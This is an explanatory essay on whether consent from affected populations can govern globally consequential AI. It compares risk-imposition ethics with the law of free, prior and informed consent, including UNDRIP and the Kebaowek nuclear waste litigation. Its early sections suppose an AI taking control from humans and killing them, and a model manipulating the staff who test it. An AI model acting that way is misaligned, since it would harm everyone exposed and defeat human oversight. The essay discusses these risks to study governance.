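# Can consent from affected populations legitimately apply to globally consequential AI?

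## What does it mean to ask for consent to AI that affects everyone?

Consent is a voluntary and sufficiently informed act by which someone permits what would otherwise wrong them. A patient consents to an operation, and a homeowner consents to a guest staying the night. Globally consequential AI is AI whose development or deployment could seriously affect people everywhere, including people who do not use it. It is not obvious that consent can govern such systems, because most familiar practices of consent involve one person or a few people who can be found and asked. The best-known standard for asking a whole group is free, prior and informed consent (FPIC), under which an Indigenous people decides on measures that affect it. Advanced AI could affect about eight billion people, and there is no settled account of how to ask them or what should follow if some refused.

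In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) compares the decision to release an advanced AI model to a choice made in a taxi. A passenger is riding with two close family members when a drawbridge ahead begins to lift. The driver asks whether to try to jump it, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would say no. Häggström then turns to Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who in August 2025 had yet to decide whether to release the model GPT-5. His decision also involved a modest benefit, a useful product for many millions of customers, weighed against a chance that the system would be able and inclined to take control of the world from humans, and perhaps to kill them all.

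Häggström draws three differences between the cases. The passenger knows the odds of a crash, whereas nobody has a reliable estimate for a new AI model. The stakes are also much larger with AI, since GPT-5 might do far more good than saving five minutes, but eight billion lives could be lost instead of four. Finally, the driver asks the passengers for permission, while Altman had asked very few of those eight billion people, perhaps none. Häggström thinks all three differences give Altman a stronger duty of restraint than the driver has. This is least obvious for the stakes, because the benefits grow along with the dangers, and a reader who expects enormous benefits from AI may weigh them differently. But a driver would owe passengers the chance to say no even if the odds were known exactly and the passengers stood to gain a great deal.

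The comparison depends on the danger being real. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) describes human extinction through AI as a subject of mainstream scientific and policy debate, on which human estimates still differ widely. The 10% comes from asking 241 language models from 33 developers one survey question. Almost all of them named loss of control over AI as the most likely cause. Language models are trained on human writing, so their answers are weak evidence about the risk itself. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026) says none of its catastrophic scenarios is inevitable, but argues that the warnings should be taken seriously because many of the experts behind them are independent of the industry.

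People inside the industry give similar warnings. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, who has put the chance of a civilization-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25%. Amodei may be wrong, but a developer who believes the risk is that high can hardly tell the people exposed to it that it is too speculative to mention.

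### What consent changes

To consent is to waive a right. *Consent in Clinical Research* says that consent communicates an intention to make it the case that another person "would not wrong you by treating you in a certain way". Woodard's *Bad Sex and Consent* quotes the legal philosopher Heidi Hurd's example of consent turning a trespass into a dinner party. The guests walk into somebody else's house, as a burglar does, but they wrong nobody because the host has consented.

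According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, the waiver works only if the person has the capacity to decide, understands what is proposed and agrees voluntarily. The entry also describes consent as one party agreeing to another party's doing a particular thing, under a particular description. Someone who agrees to a blood test has therefore not agreed to surgery.

Consent also applies only to the person who gives it. Suppose the passenger in the taxi says yes and the two relatives say nothing. If the driver jumps, he or she doesn't wrong the passenger, but still wrongs the relatives and anyone on the ship whom the car might hit. Even unanimous consent wouldn't make the jump a good idea, because the reasons against dying for five minutes would be as strong as before. Woodard makes a related point about sex, arguing that much of it harms or wrongs people who consented.

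Consent can waive a right only if there is a right to waive. A baker who opens a better shop across the street from a rival may ruin the rival's business, but doesn't need the rival's permission. Singh (2022), in *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy*, is therefore too broad, if taken literally, in suggesting that, ideally, anyone whom an action might adversely affect must consent to it. The difference matters for AI because its effects are so mixed. Häggström expects that advanced AI, even without a catastrophe, would wreak havoc across the labour market and transform society. A claim not to have one's trade made obsolete is much more contestable than a claim not to be killed, which is about as secure as moral claims get. Someone who says that AI needs consent because it will "affect everyone" may be relying on either claim.

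### Consultation, participation, popularity and legitimacy

Public argument about AI often uses "consent" to mean other things, such as consultation. Consultation is seeking the views of affected people, who may or may not be able to change the outcome. A driver who asks what the passengers think, listens carefully and then jumps the bridge has consulted them. Consultation can greatly improve a decision even if nobody affected has agreed to it.

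Participation gives people a share in making the decision. If the three passengers vote and one is outvoted, that passenger has taken part without agreeing to the risk. The passenger may still have good reasons to accept the result, but those reasons concern the fairness of the procedure, which would have to justify the risk in place of consent.

Häggström cites polls that suggest a silent majority, at least in the West, for slowing the race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans). These polls are useful evidence of what people want, but answering a pollster neither permits nor forbids anything, so a poll in favour of rapid development would not have licensed it either.

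Legitimacy is the easiest of the four to mistake for consent, because one old theory derives it from consent. It is the standing of a decision-maker, or of a decision, to bind people, including those who disagree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) separates a descriptive sense of the word from a normative one. The sociologist Max Weber used the descriptive sense, in which a regime is legitimate if the people under it believe in its authority. In the normative sense, a ruler can lack the right to rule even if everyone believes in the ruler's authority and obeys. John Locke held that this right comes only from the consent of the governed. Rival accounts derive it from a process that lets all relevant persons take part as equals, so under them a law can bind someone who voted against it and never consented to it in any ordinary sense.

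Häggström's own demand falls somewhere between these ideas. He doubts that medicine's informed consent can apply to projects on this scale, and asks instead for "democratically legitimate collective consent", meaning elections in which AI risk is the central campaign issue and voters are well informed. He is asking for legitimacy through participation, which may well be the right demand, but such an election would still leave a minority who had said no.

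### Wronging a person, and deciding for everyone

One complaint in the taxi case is that the driver would wrong the passengers by exposing them to danger without their permission. The other is that the driver has no standing to make this decision for them. Philosophers have mostly treated the two in separate literatures, discussing the first as risk imposition, which means exposing others to a chance of harm whether or not the harm occurs.

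OpenAI's release of GPT-5 may have wronged people even though no catastrophe followed. Maheshwari (2024), in *A unificationist approach to wrongful pure risking*, discusses a case in which Bill finds Joe asleep, holds a gun to his head for fun and pulls the trigger, with a one in six chance of killing him. The gun does not fire. Most people judge that Bill acted wrongly, but they disagree about why. Some philosophers look for something that the risk itself did to Joe, such as narrowing his safe options. Placani, in *When the Risk of Harm Harms*, holds that intentionally imposing a risk on someone who has not consented can both wrong and harm that person. Maheshwari defends a simpler explanation, that risking a killing is wrong because killing is wrong. This fits the thought that the wrong grows with the harm at stake, and if it is correct, gambling with everyone's life is wrong because killing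 everyone would be gravely wrong.

Bill, however, had no good reason to pull the trigger, while AI developers say they have very good reasons for their work. Maheshwari allows that benefits can outweigh the reasons against a risk, as they seem to when people drive to work. Placani similarly holds that imposing a risk is wrongful when, on the balance of reasons, one ought not to do it. A lack of consent can therefore give rise to a complaint, but assessing that complaint also requires considering why the risk was imposed.

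Small risks make the matter harder. The political philosopher Robert Nozick asked how small a probability of violating someone's rights is enough to violate those rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk points out that if any probability is enough, nobody could drive a car in a town where other people live. The entry proposes a right against risk that other considerations can override, but this leaves open when they do. A probability cut-off looks arbitrary, because the same rights-based tradition counts even the theft of a single pin as a violation. *Probability, normalcy and the right against risk imposition* (Smith, 2024) tries to resolve such puzzles by distinguishing risk as probability from a second notion of risk, based on what is normal.

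Häggström runs into the same trouble with numbers. He would not object to a chance of 10⁻³⁰ that a model ends civilization, since crossing a street probably carries a greater one. At one in a million, the expected toll is

8,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 8,000 deaths,

which he calls "an awful lot of corpses" for a single product. Yet he declines to rest a prohibition on that sum, because multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses leads to absurd results elsewhere. He is firmer about present risk, which he judges to be well into double-digit percentages, and he puts the burden of showing otherwise on the developers.

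Even if they met that burden, the question of who gets to decide that a risk is small enough would remain. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has proposed the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction that a person would accept in return for the benefits of AI, and has put his own at 2%. There is nothing wrong with that as a statement of his own attitude, but it gives him no authority to accept a 2% risk for anybody else. A chief executive with a lower number doesn't have that authority either.

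A claim about benefits does not establish a developer's authority either. The political philosopher John Simmons distinguishes showing that having a state is better than having none from showing that a particular state has the right to rule its people. Similarly, a frontier developer (a company that builds the most capable AI models of its time) could be right that its work will benefit humanity and still lack the standing to decide on humanity's behalf. The analogy is imperfect, since states issue commands, while a developer can change how safe other people are without ordering them to do anything.

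In *Dominating Risk Impositions*, Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022) argue that people who impose risks dominate others when they can expose them to danger at will and with impunity. They find this objectionable even if the danger never materializes, just as a slave with a kind master is still a slave. Their leading example comes from Chandler, Arizona, where in 2018 residents threw rocks at self-driving cars being tested on their streets and slashed the tyres. One of the cars had nearly hit a ten-year-old boy, whose mother complained, "They didn't ask us if we wanted to be part of their beta test." On this view, the residents' grievance about the risk was in large part about who controlled it.

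Consent and checks on power overlap only partly. Laws, inspectors and courts could take away a company's power to act at will without any resident having agreed to anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a doctor monitored closely enough to prevent abuse must still ask a patient before operating. Good oversight may give a decision-maker standing without resolving an individual's complaint that no one asked them.

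### Which decision, and whose consent?

In February 2026, the columnist Steven Boykey Sidley called for a public vote on AI in Daily Maverick's *When did the rest of us consent to AI?*, but admitted he had no idea what the ballot would ask. This is a serious problem because people consent to something as it is described to them. They could be asked to consent to at least four different things: training a model, using it inside the company, releasing it, or the whole enterprise of building superintelligence.

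Häggström starts from the decision to release a model, which is the one the public sees, but asking for consent at that point may be too late. Developers test a model for dangerous abilities before release, and testers have to use the model to do this, so it is already in use inside the company. If the model were dangerously good at manipulating people, the first people exposed would be the staff testing for that ability. Anyone who takes this risk seriously has a reason to ask for consent before internal use, or before the training that could create the ability.

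Asking for consent to one release at a time also ignores how risks add up. If every new model carried an independent 2% chance of ending civilization, the chance of surviving *n* releases would be 0.98ⁿ, which drops below one half at the 35th release. Someone could accept the risk of each release without ever accepting the total. Rivalry between companies makes the problem worse. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* recounts that Elon Musk has indicated he joined the race because he believed it would happen without him. A refusal that bound only one company would therefore do little about the danger, so the paper treats the whole enterprise as the thing to decide on, through coordination among all relevant governments and companies. But with a question that broad, nobody can describe in much detail what consent would permit.

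Who would have to be asked depends on the effect. Users deal directly with the developer and can at least decline the product. People who live beside a data centre, or the power plant that feeds it, may never use the product, but officials know where they live and can ask them. The people of Chandler were in a similar position, and the trials there did eventually stop. But the companies had moved their testing to Arizona from states with stricter rules, so a local refusal may only move the risk elsewhere. Other effects would reach everyone, such as a loss of control over AI or an upheaval in work and society that no country could avoid. One person can belong to all three groups, and might gladly use a chatbot, oppose a nearby data centre, and never have heard of the extinction risk.

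## What does free, prior and informed consent require?

Free, prior and informed consent (FPIC) came out of governments' experience of asking whole peoples for permission, which began long before anyone proposed doing so for AI. It covers whom to ask, when to ask them and what they need to know. *Free, prior and informed consent* (2018), a study by the UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, explains the basis for the standard and its elements. The Expert Mechanism is a panel of seven independent experts who advise the UN Human Rights Council, and governments have no legal duty to follow the panel's advice.

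### From treaties to UNDRIP

The Expert Mechanism traces the standard to the treaties that Indigenous peoples and states made with each other over several hundred years. Two of the treaties it cites mention consent explicitly. In the 1868 Treaty of Fort Laramie, the United States promised to let no white people pass through a large area of Sioux territory unless the Sioux first consented. Treaty No. 6, which the Cree and other nations made with the British Crown in 1876, also refers to a requirement of consent. The consent of a people was thus a familiar legal idea in the nineteenth century, but governments often broke such promises. The United States took the Black Hills from the Sioux in 1877, and in 1980 its Supreme Court held that it owed them compensation.

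The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labour agency, wrote the first modern conventions on Indigenous peoples. Its Convention 107 of 1957 barred governments from removing Indigenous populations from their territories without their free consent, except for reasons of national security, the population's own health or national economic development. A government that wanted to build a dam could easily appeal to the economic exception. Indigenous Foundations' *ILO Convention 107* describes the goals as largely assimilationist. The convention's drafters placed Indigenous populations "at a less advanced stage" and thought it inevitable that they would lose their tribal characteristics, which left little basis for a lasting right to decide as a people.

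ILO Convention 169, from 1989, dropped that expectation. Article 6 requires governments to consult Indigenous peoples, through their representative institutions, whenever they consider laws or administrative measures that may affect those peoples directly. The consultation must be in good faith and aim to reach agreement or consent. Article 16 is stricter about relocation and requires free and informed consent. But a government that cannot obtain consent may still move people after a legal procedure, such as a public inquiry, in which they can put their case.

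The convention binds the states that ratify it, many of them in Latin America. Its drafters did not specifically address self-determination, the right of a people to decide its own political status and its economic, social and cultural development. The Expert Mechanism says this is why the consent requirement in the United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007), or UNDRIP, goes further than the convention.

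Work on UNDRIP began in 1982, and Indigenous representatives took part in the drafting. The General Assembly adopted it on 13 September 2007 by 143 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Declaration on Rights of Indigenous Peoples* lists the four opponents as Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. The first three all complained that the text gave Indigenous peoples a veto. By 2014, UN member states had unanimously reaffirmed their support for the declaration, according to Amnesty International's *Public Participation in Decision-Making* (2025), a guide for human rights researchers.

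Unlike Convention 169, UNDRIP is not a binding treaty. The Expert Mechanism plays down the difference because it thinks UNDRIP only spells out how existing rights in binding human rights treaties apply to Indigenous peoples. If so, the legal force of FPIC depends on how much of it follows from those treaties.

### The wording of the six articles

Six articles of UNDRIP mention the standard, but they don't all give consent the same role. Article 10 has the strictest wording: "No relocation shall take place without" the consent of the people concerned. The government must also agree fair compensation with them and, where possible, offer the option of return. Unlike Convention 169, Article 10 has no fallback. Article 29 similarly requires states to take effective measures to ensure that nobody stores or disposes of hazardous materials on Indigenous lands without consent, which covers a private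 company's waste as well as the state's own.

Article 10 makes consent a condition of relocation, but Articles 19 and 32 make it the aim of consultation. Under Article 19, states must consult and cooperate in good faith "in order to obtain" consent before they adopt laws or administrative measures that may affect an Indigenous people. Article 32 uses the same wording for projects that affect a people's lands or resources, such as mines. A government can consult in good faith and still not obtain consent. Neither article has a rule for that case, and much of the dispute over whether the right includes refusal comes from this gap.

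The drafters probably chose this wording deliberately, since they wrote a stricter rule in Article 10 and a looser one in Article 30. Article 30 permits military activities on Indigenous lands when a relevant public interest justifies them, provided the state consults the people first.

The strict articles cover two fairly specific events, while Article 19 could cover almost anything a government does. Australia objected that the article might oblige states to consult Indigenous peoples about every aspect of law that could affect them. The Expert Mechanism accepts that it extends to laws for the whole of society, since these can affect Indigenous peoples in ways they don't affect others. But it requires consent, rather than just consultation, only on matters of fundamental importance to a people's rights, survival, dignity and well-being.

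Articles 11 and 28 of the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples give peoples a claim to redress when others have acted without their consent. Article 11 covers cultural, intellectual, religious and spiritual property that others took, and Article 28 covers land that others took, used or damaged. Redress can mean returning the land or, where that is impossible, fair compensation. Peoples who were not asked for consent can still have a claim long after the project is finished.

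### Why peoples have this right

The Expert Mechanism treats free, prior and informed consent (FPIC) primarily as self-determination applied to particular proposals. During decolonization, international law came to recognize that subjected peoples could recover control of their resources and their futures. The Expert Mechanism takes this to include being able to "freely refuse or accept" offers and projects that affect them.

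A second ground is freedom from racial discrimination. European powers used the Doctrine of Discovery and other doctrines of conquest to justify taking Indigenous land. These doctrines rested on racial theories that Indigenous peoples were inferior and could not own land or decide their own futures. Asking for their consent treats them as owners and decision-makers. In 1997 the Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination, which monitors the UN treaty on the subject, called on states to take no decision directly relating to Indigenous peoples' rights and interests without their informed consent.

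The panel also names the control of lands and the protection of culture, which it regards as inseparable. Amnesty International explains that a project could irreparably harm a people's culture, and so its existence as a people, by damaging sacred sites or ending a traditional livelihood. Finally, the panel hopes that FPIC will correct some of the power imbalance between Indigenous peoples and states.

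Much of the case for requiring this consent rests on who the people are and what states have done to them, as well as on what a project would do. A non-Indigenous farmer might lose as much to a dam as an Indigenous neighbour, and whether any of these grounds extends to non-Indigenous people is a separate question.

### Free, prior and informed

"Free" means without intimidation, coercion, manipulation or harassment. The Expert Mechanism adds that a consultation must not restrict people's access to existing services, so officials may not hint that a village will lose its clinic if it refuses. The parties should deal with each other in good faith, without threats, violence or the use of criminal law against opponents.

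Amnesty International goes further and lists unequal bargaining power among the things that make consent unfree. Taken literally, that standard would invalidate nearly every agreement between an Indigenous people and a state or a mining company. A real negotiation could meet the Expert Mechanism's standard, which asks states to reduce the imbalance, for example by employing independent facilitators.

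The requirement that consent be free also applies to how it is sought. The people chooses its own representatives under its own laws and customs. It has a part in designing the consultation, including the methods, timetable and meeting places, and may follow its own written protocol. It should not feel compelled to take part or to continue. This is more power than a patient has, who can refuse an operation but can't redesign the hospital's consent procedure. The extra power makes sense because a state that chose the people's representatives could often determine their answer.

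Consent is "prior" if it comes before any decision that allows a proposal to proceed. The Expert Mechanism wants consultation to start while planners are still conceiving and designing the project, before they settle the crucial details. Amnesty International thinks a government that grants a licence first has probably failed this requirement, and may have shown that it never regarded cancellation as an option.

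"Prior" also means leaving people enough time to decide. Delegates often have no mandate to decide on the spot. They take the proposal home to a community meeting, come back with questions or a counter-proposal, and then take the reply home again.

For its consent to be "informed", a people must know the project's nature, size, pace, scope and reversibility, the reasons for it and the areas it would affect. It must also know what compensation or share of the benefits is on offer, and all the harm that could result. The information must be accurate, objective and in a language the people understand, and should be presented orally if necessary.

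None of this helps much if only the developer's engineers can interpret the documents. The Expert Mechanism therefore asks states to fund the people's own institutions and give them access to independent technical advice, without making those institutions dependent on the state. It also asks that the people help assess a project's likely impact. Outside experts cannot do this alone. As Amnesty International points out, officials may not know where a people's burial grounds or sacred sites are, and so can't say how the project would affect those sites.

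It is hard for a single act of consent to be both prior and informed. People have the most influence at the design stage, when planners know least about a project's effects. By the time a full impact assessment exists, the plans may be too advanced to change easily.

### Consent over the life of a project

FPIC avoids part of this difficulty because it requires more than a single signature. The Expert Mechanism describes a process of dialogue and negotiation that runs from planning to implementation and follow-up. The people must be able to consent to each relevant aspect of a project, so a general agreement that ignores later phases or the full extent of the impact does not meet the standard. For instance, a people that agrees to exploratory drilling has not yet agreed to a mine. The parties should also set times to review and renew the consent.

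Each consent must be explicit, and in most if not all cases the panel expects a written agreement signed by a legitimate authority of the people. The panel also holds that when Indigenous peoples live in voluntary isolation, their decision to avoid contact can itself express non-consent. The state should then leave them alone and protect their territory.

Although consent is ongoing, Amnesty International holds that a people should not arbitrarily withdraw consent it has properly given. A people may reasonably withdraw consent if the project affects its land in ways nobody foresaw, or if the project's workers commit serious offences. If the developer hid relevant information, the consent was never informed. The limit on withdrawal is understandable, since few companies would start building a dam if a people could withdraw permission at any time. But it makes FPIC more like a contract than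 like consent to medical treatment, which a patient can usually withdraw without giving a reason.

The people can also change what is proposed, rather than only answer yes or no to a plan the developer has chosen. James Anaya, a former UN special rapporteur on the rights of Indigenous peoples, said that consent is not "simply a 'yes' to a predetermined decision". A people may propose an alternative, such as a different route for a road or a different model of development. It may also withhold consent until the government corrects a fault in the process.

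### A right of peoples, not of their members

UNDRIP distinguishes between peoples and individuals. Article 7, for instance, gives "indigenous individuals" the rights to life and liberty, but the six articles on consent refer only to peoples. The Expert Mechanism concludes that individual members can neither hold nor exercise the right to free, prior and informed consent, and that to "individualize" it would frustrate its purpose.

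Amnesty International gives an example of individual consent without collective consent. Many Indigenous communities own their land collectively by custom. A government may offer to formalize their ownership but recognize only individual titles, dividing the territory into private plots. Members in desperate need then sell their plots to outsiders, and the territory breaks up. The people as a whole never agreed to give up its land, even though every seller may have understood and agreed to the sale.

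A taxi passenger's consent waives only the passenger's own claims. FPIC is a collective right, so when a people consents through its own institutions, the project may go ahead on land that also belongs to members who argued against it. Those members are in much the same position as outvoted citizens. They have not consented, so if anything binds them, it is the legitimacy of their people's institutions. FPIC is therefore consent between a people and a state, but within the people it is a form of collective decision-making.

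The Expert Mechanism advises each people to settle at the start how it will decide, including how much agreement counts as consent. The International Finance Corporation, the part of the World Bank Group that lends to private companies, states that consent need not be unanimous. Amnesty International calls this overly simplistic, because it matters who disagrees and why. If a project would take farmland and everyone who lives off that land opposes it, the others can't simply outvote them. The same goes for a decision that most of the women oppose.

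Outsiders have no easy way to correct such problems. The Expert Mechanism wants all parties to ensure that women, young people and people with disabilities have a voice, and warns that men may dominate the governance of some communities. But if a state rejects a people's chosen institutions as unrepresentative, it interferes with the self-determination that FPIC is supposed to protect. Some states also use a community's divisions as an excuse not to deal with it at all.

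Some governments have rejected the idea of collective human rights more generally. After voting for UNDRIP in 2007, Britain said that human rights are universal and equal, and that it did not accept collective human rights in international law. Its one exception was self-determination, the right from which the Expert Mechanism derives FPIC. But Britain regarded the self-determination in UNDRIP as a new right, separate from the one all peoples already have. Sweden held that individual human rights prevail over the collective rights in the text. Under either position, it is unclear how individual rights alone would protect a shared territory from being sold plot by plot.

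### Information, consultation and consent

Amnesty International distinguishes three levels of participation, each of which includes the one before. At the first level, information, people learn of a decision early enough to lobby, sue or protest, but nobody asks for their views. Consultation adds a dialogue in which the authorities must respond to what people tell them and justify any suggestion they reject. Under free, prior and informed consent (FPIC), the authorities consult an Indigenous people to obtain its consent, and where a decision risks significant harm to its rights, they go ahead only if it agrees.

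The guide illustrates the levels with three projects. A new traffic layout that temporarily slows the journey to school calls for information. Knocking down a slum and building better housing elsewhere calls for consultation. Moving an Indigenous people off its land to make way for a mine calls for consent. The slum's residents would lose their homes too, so the level depends on who is affected as well as how badly.

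The Expert Mechanism reads the duty to "consult and cooperate" under UNDRIP as giving Indigenous peoples a right to influence the outcome, not just to be heard. But people can influence a decision without agreeing to it, and it is easy to present their influence as agreement.

Jovsset Ánte Sara, a young Sami reindeer herder in Norway, went to court over an order to cull his herd, and the Supreme Court ruled against him in 2017. The court supported its decision by citing the participation of the Sami Parliament, the elected body that represents the Sami, although the state had not obtained consent. The Expert Mechanism fears that such reasoning will discourage Indigenous peoples from taking part at all, since a court may later cite their participation to support a decision they never accepted.

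## Does a right to consent include a right to refuse?

The Sami Parliament took part in the Norwegian process without agreeing to the result, and the state went ahead anyway. Whether a state may do this is the most disputed point in the law of FPIC. Articles 19 and 32 of UNDRIP contain no rule for what happens after a refusal. Governments usually ask whether Indigenous peoples have a veto, the power to block a decision whatever others want, but the word doesn't appear in UNDRIP. There are three main readings of what the text requires.

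On one reading, consent without the power to refuse is only consultation. According to the legal blog Administrative Law Matters, Kebaowek First Nation, an Algonquin community in Quebec, argued when it opposed a nuclear waste site that UNDRIP requires consent rather than merely consultation. The law firm First Peoples Law (2026) quotes the community's chief, Lance Haymond, in its weekly report as saying that when others decide about his people's lands and waters without their consent, "reconciliation remains an empty promise". The ordinary meaning of "consent" favours this reading, since a surgeon who operates after the patient refuses does not have consent.

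Agreement is also weaker evidence of consent when people believe they cannot refuse. Between 1975 and 2015, First Nations signed formal agreements on 198 mining projects in Canada. The UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples says that some of these agreements covered projects the First Nations did not want but believed they could not object to. They may have signed only because they preferred compensation to nothing.

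A second reading treats FPIC as a duty to negotiate in good faith towards agreement. In 2009 James Anaya, then the UN special rapporteur, wrote that UNDRIP emphasizes consultations "in the nature of negotiations towards mutually acceptable arrangements". He contrasted these consultations, which have to come before the decision, with procedures that merely inform people of what officials have already decided. A government that arrives with a fixed plan breaks this duty, even if its officials listen. But if the talks fail, the government may still approve the whole project without a deal, which leaves the people in a weak bargaining position.

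On the third reading, the duty grows with the gravity of the impact, and consent becomes mandatory for the gravest. The Expert Mechanism describes this as a "sliding scale". It cites the same 2009 report by Anaya for the rule that a state needs consent when a project is likely to have a significant, direct impact on a people's lives, land or resources. Anaya therefore treats negotiation as the general duty but requires something stronger in serious cases. This reading fits the text of UNDRIP fairly well, because the declaration uses its strictest wording only for relocation and hazardous waste.

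### Consent for the gravest cases

The best-known authority for the graduated reading is *Saramaka People v. Suriname*, which the Inter-American Court of Human Rights decided in 2007. The Saramaka are a people descended from Africans who escaped slavery. As Canada's Federal Court described the ruling in *Kebaowek First Nation v. Canadian Nuclear Laboratories* (2025), Suriname had to consult the Saramaka about development in their territory from an early stage, according to their customs and with the aim of reaching agreement. For "large-scale development or investment projects that would have a major impact", it also had to obtain their free, prior and informed consent.

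The Inter-American Court took its reason for the stricter rule from Rodolfo Stavenhagen, an earlier UN special rapporteur. He observed that large projects tend to bring profound social and economic changes, which the authorities promoting them often fail to understand, let alone foresee. This is a good reason to want more than consultation, because officials who can't predict the damage can't give much assurance that they have taken it into account.

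"Major impact" is a vague threshold. Colombia's Constitutional Court has instead made consent mandatory for projects that would displace a people, store toxic waste, or put the group's existence at risk. This list is easier to apply, but a project could do a great deal of harm without being on it.

Any graduated rule also gives power to whoever measures the impact. A company has an incentive to rate the effects of its project as minor. The Expert Mechanism therefore starts from the affected people's own view of the impact and gives them a major part in assessing it. It also takes into account earlier encroachments and historical injustices. A new road that would matter little to most communities might seriously harm a people that has already lost most of its forest.

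The Expert Mechanism says that peoples are entitled to withhold consent, but that arguments about vetoes largely undermine the legitimacy of FPIC. It writes that a refusal is "expected to convince the other party not to take the risk of proceeding", which, taken alone, would make a refusal little more than strong advice. A people may also refuse because it distrusts the whole consultation, and it would then need more protection than a chance to persuade the other party. The Expert Mechanism reports numerous cases of people being harassed, arrested or even killed for resisting "trap-like" consultation offers.

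In later paragraphs, however, the Expert Mechanism adds that a state that proceeds after a refusal enters "a legal grey area" and may have to defend itself in court. Article 46 of UNDRIP allows states to limit its rights only when the limit is non-discriminatory and strictly necessary, either to protect other people's rights or to meet the most compelling requirements of a democratic society. The Expert Mechanism places the burden of proof on the state. It also quotes Anaya's view that a commercial purpose, private gain or raising revenue is not a valid public objective. That would rule out the usual justification for a mine, and the Expert Mechanism accepts that large development projects will often be difficult to justify.

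A state that meets the test still owes safeguards such as compensation and a share of the benefits, and a court or similar body must be able to review its decision. The Expert Mechanism thus recognizes a right to refuse that a state may override only in exceptional circumstances. Some institutions have gone further and adopted a policy of stopping when a people says no. The UN Global Compact, a UN initiative for businesses, advises its member companies to do so.

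### Kebaowek and the nuclear waste site

The Kebaowek case tested these readings on hazardous waste, the subject of one of UNDRIP's strict articles. Canadian Nuclear Laboratories runs a research site at Chalk River, Ontario, in the unceded traditional territory of the Algonquin peoples. In 2017 it applied to build a permanent disposal facility there for up to one million cubic metres of low-level radioactive waste. The waste would lie in an 18-metre-high mound about a kilometre from the Ottawa River. The engineers designed the mound to last 550 years, and the radioactivity should fall to inconsequential levels in about 300.

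There were good reasons for the project. About 90% of the waste was already at Chalk River or would come from there, and the existing storage did not meet modern international standards. Kebaowek's reserve is about 150 kilometres away, and the site is outside the area where Kebaowek claims Aboriginal title, a form of collective ownership in Canadian law. Guards and fences had kept the public out since the 1940s. But the facility would make that exclusion permanent on land where Kebaowek's members could otherwise have hoped to hunt and fish again.

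The two sides disagreed early about how the consultation should run. Kebaowek learned of the plan in 2016 and asked for an agreement on the process in 2019. The regulator, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, directed it to funds already given to the Algonquin tribal council. In December 2021 the council withdrew from that arrangement, objecting that the commission could not use it to avoid consulting the council's member communities. Kebaowek obtained its own agreement in April 2022, after the commission refused to postpone a hearing. The commission kept the record open for further evidence until May 2023 and approved the facility in January 2024.

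Under section 35 of Canada's constitution, the government must consult Indigenous peoples about decisions that may affect their rights and, where appropriate, accommodate their concerns. The Supreme Court places this duty on a spectrum. For a weak claim or a minor effect, the government may only have to give notice, disclose information and discuss any objections. A strong claim and a serious effect may call for formal participation in the decision and written reasons. Canadian Nuclear argued that the duty owed to Kebaowek was at the low end of this spectrum but that the consultation had been at the high end.

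Kebaowek argued that UNDRIP now required more, because Parliament had passed an act in 2021 committing Canada to implement it. The commission replied that it had no power to determine how to implement UNDRIP and had to follow the existing law on consultation.

On 19 February 2025 Justice Julie Blackhawk of the Federal Court ruled that the commission was wrong, because it could consider UNDRIP and should have used it to interpret the duty to consult. *The Federal Court Finds That FPIC Is Not a Veto*, a bulletin from the law firm Fasken, quotes the ruling's best-known passages. Under the ruling, FPIC calls for deep consultation and "negotiations geared toward a mutually accepted arrangement", in a process adapted to the people's own laws, knowledge and practices. But it is "a right to a robust process" and doesn't guarantee a particular outcome. She sent the decision back to the commission.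 JFK Law, which represented Kebaowek, reports in *Implementing the United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples* that the renewed consultation was to finish by 30 September 2026.

Her account of the process is persuasive, but her reasons for denying a veto are weaker. She relied on a scholarly view that FPIC was never meant to be a *general* veto. Even if that is right, a people could still have a veto over nuclear waste. The local newspaper The Equity quotes her as accepting that Article 29 requires FPIC for the disposal of hazardous materials on Indigenous lands. But if FPIC is only a right to a process, Article 29 requires only a good process, and it is hard to see why the drafters gave hazardous waste stricter wording than ordinary projects.

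She treated *Saramaka* similarly. She quoted the passage in which the Inter-American Court imposed a duty to obtain consent, then described the court as suggesting that consent may be required in some circumstances.

### What the appeal court decided

The Federal Court of Appeal reversed the result on 16 October 2026, as Mach (2026) reports in *UNDRIP does not automatically prevail when inconsistent with Canadian law*. Writing for a unanimous court, Justice Wyman Webb held that the 2021 act provides a framework for implementing UNDRIP's articles but does not immediately implement them. Parliament must resolve any conflict between UNDRIP and Canadian law in consultation and cooperation with Indigenous peoples. Until it does, the commission may rely on the existing law of consultation, so its approval of the waste site stands.

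The appeal ruling removes the obligation that Justice Blackhawk had placed on the commission, but does little to settle what FPIC means where it applies. Lara Koerner-Yeo, one of Kebaowek's lawyers, told Mach that the ruling doesn't stop the commission from considering UNDRIP, and that the Supreme Court would probably want to clarify the law. In 2024 the Supreme Court found that the same act effectively incorporated UNDRIP's provisions into Canadian law, which is hard to reconcile with the appeal ruling. By mid-November Kebaowek had turned to the Supreme Court, according to a headline in First Peoples Law's report.

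In a separate case about the same site, Kebaowek challenged a permit that allowed the builders to disturb the habitat of a rare turtle and two species of bat. It won in the Federal Court in 2025 and on appeal in 2026. Persaud, in *Federal Court of Appeal Ruling Dismisses the Appeal of Canadian Nuclear Laboratories*, explains that the environment minister had not adequately shown why Chalk River was the best solution among the reasonable alternatives. The court sent the permit back to the minister for a new decision. Consent played no part in the ruling, and Kebaowek has so far had more success in court with endangered species law than with its right to be asked.

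### The fight over British Columbia's Declaration Act

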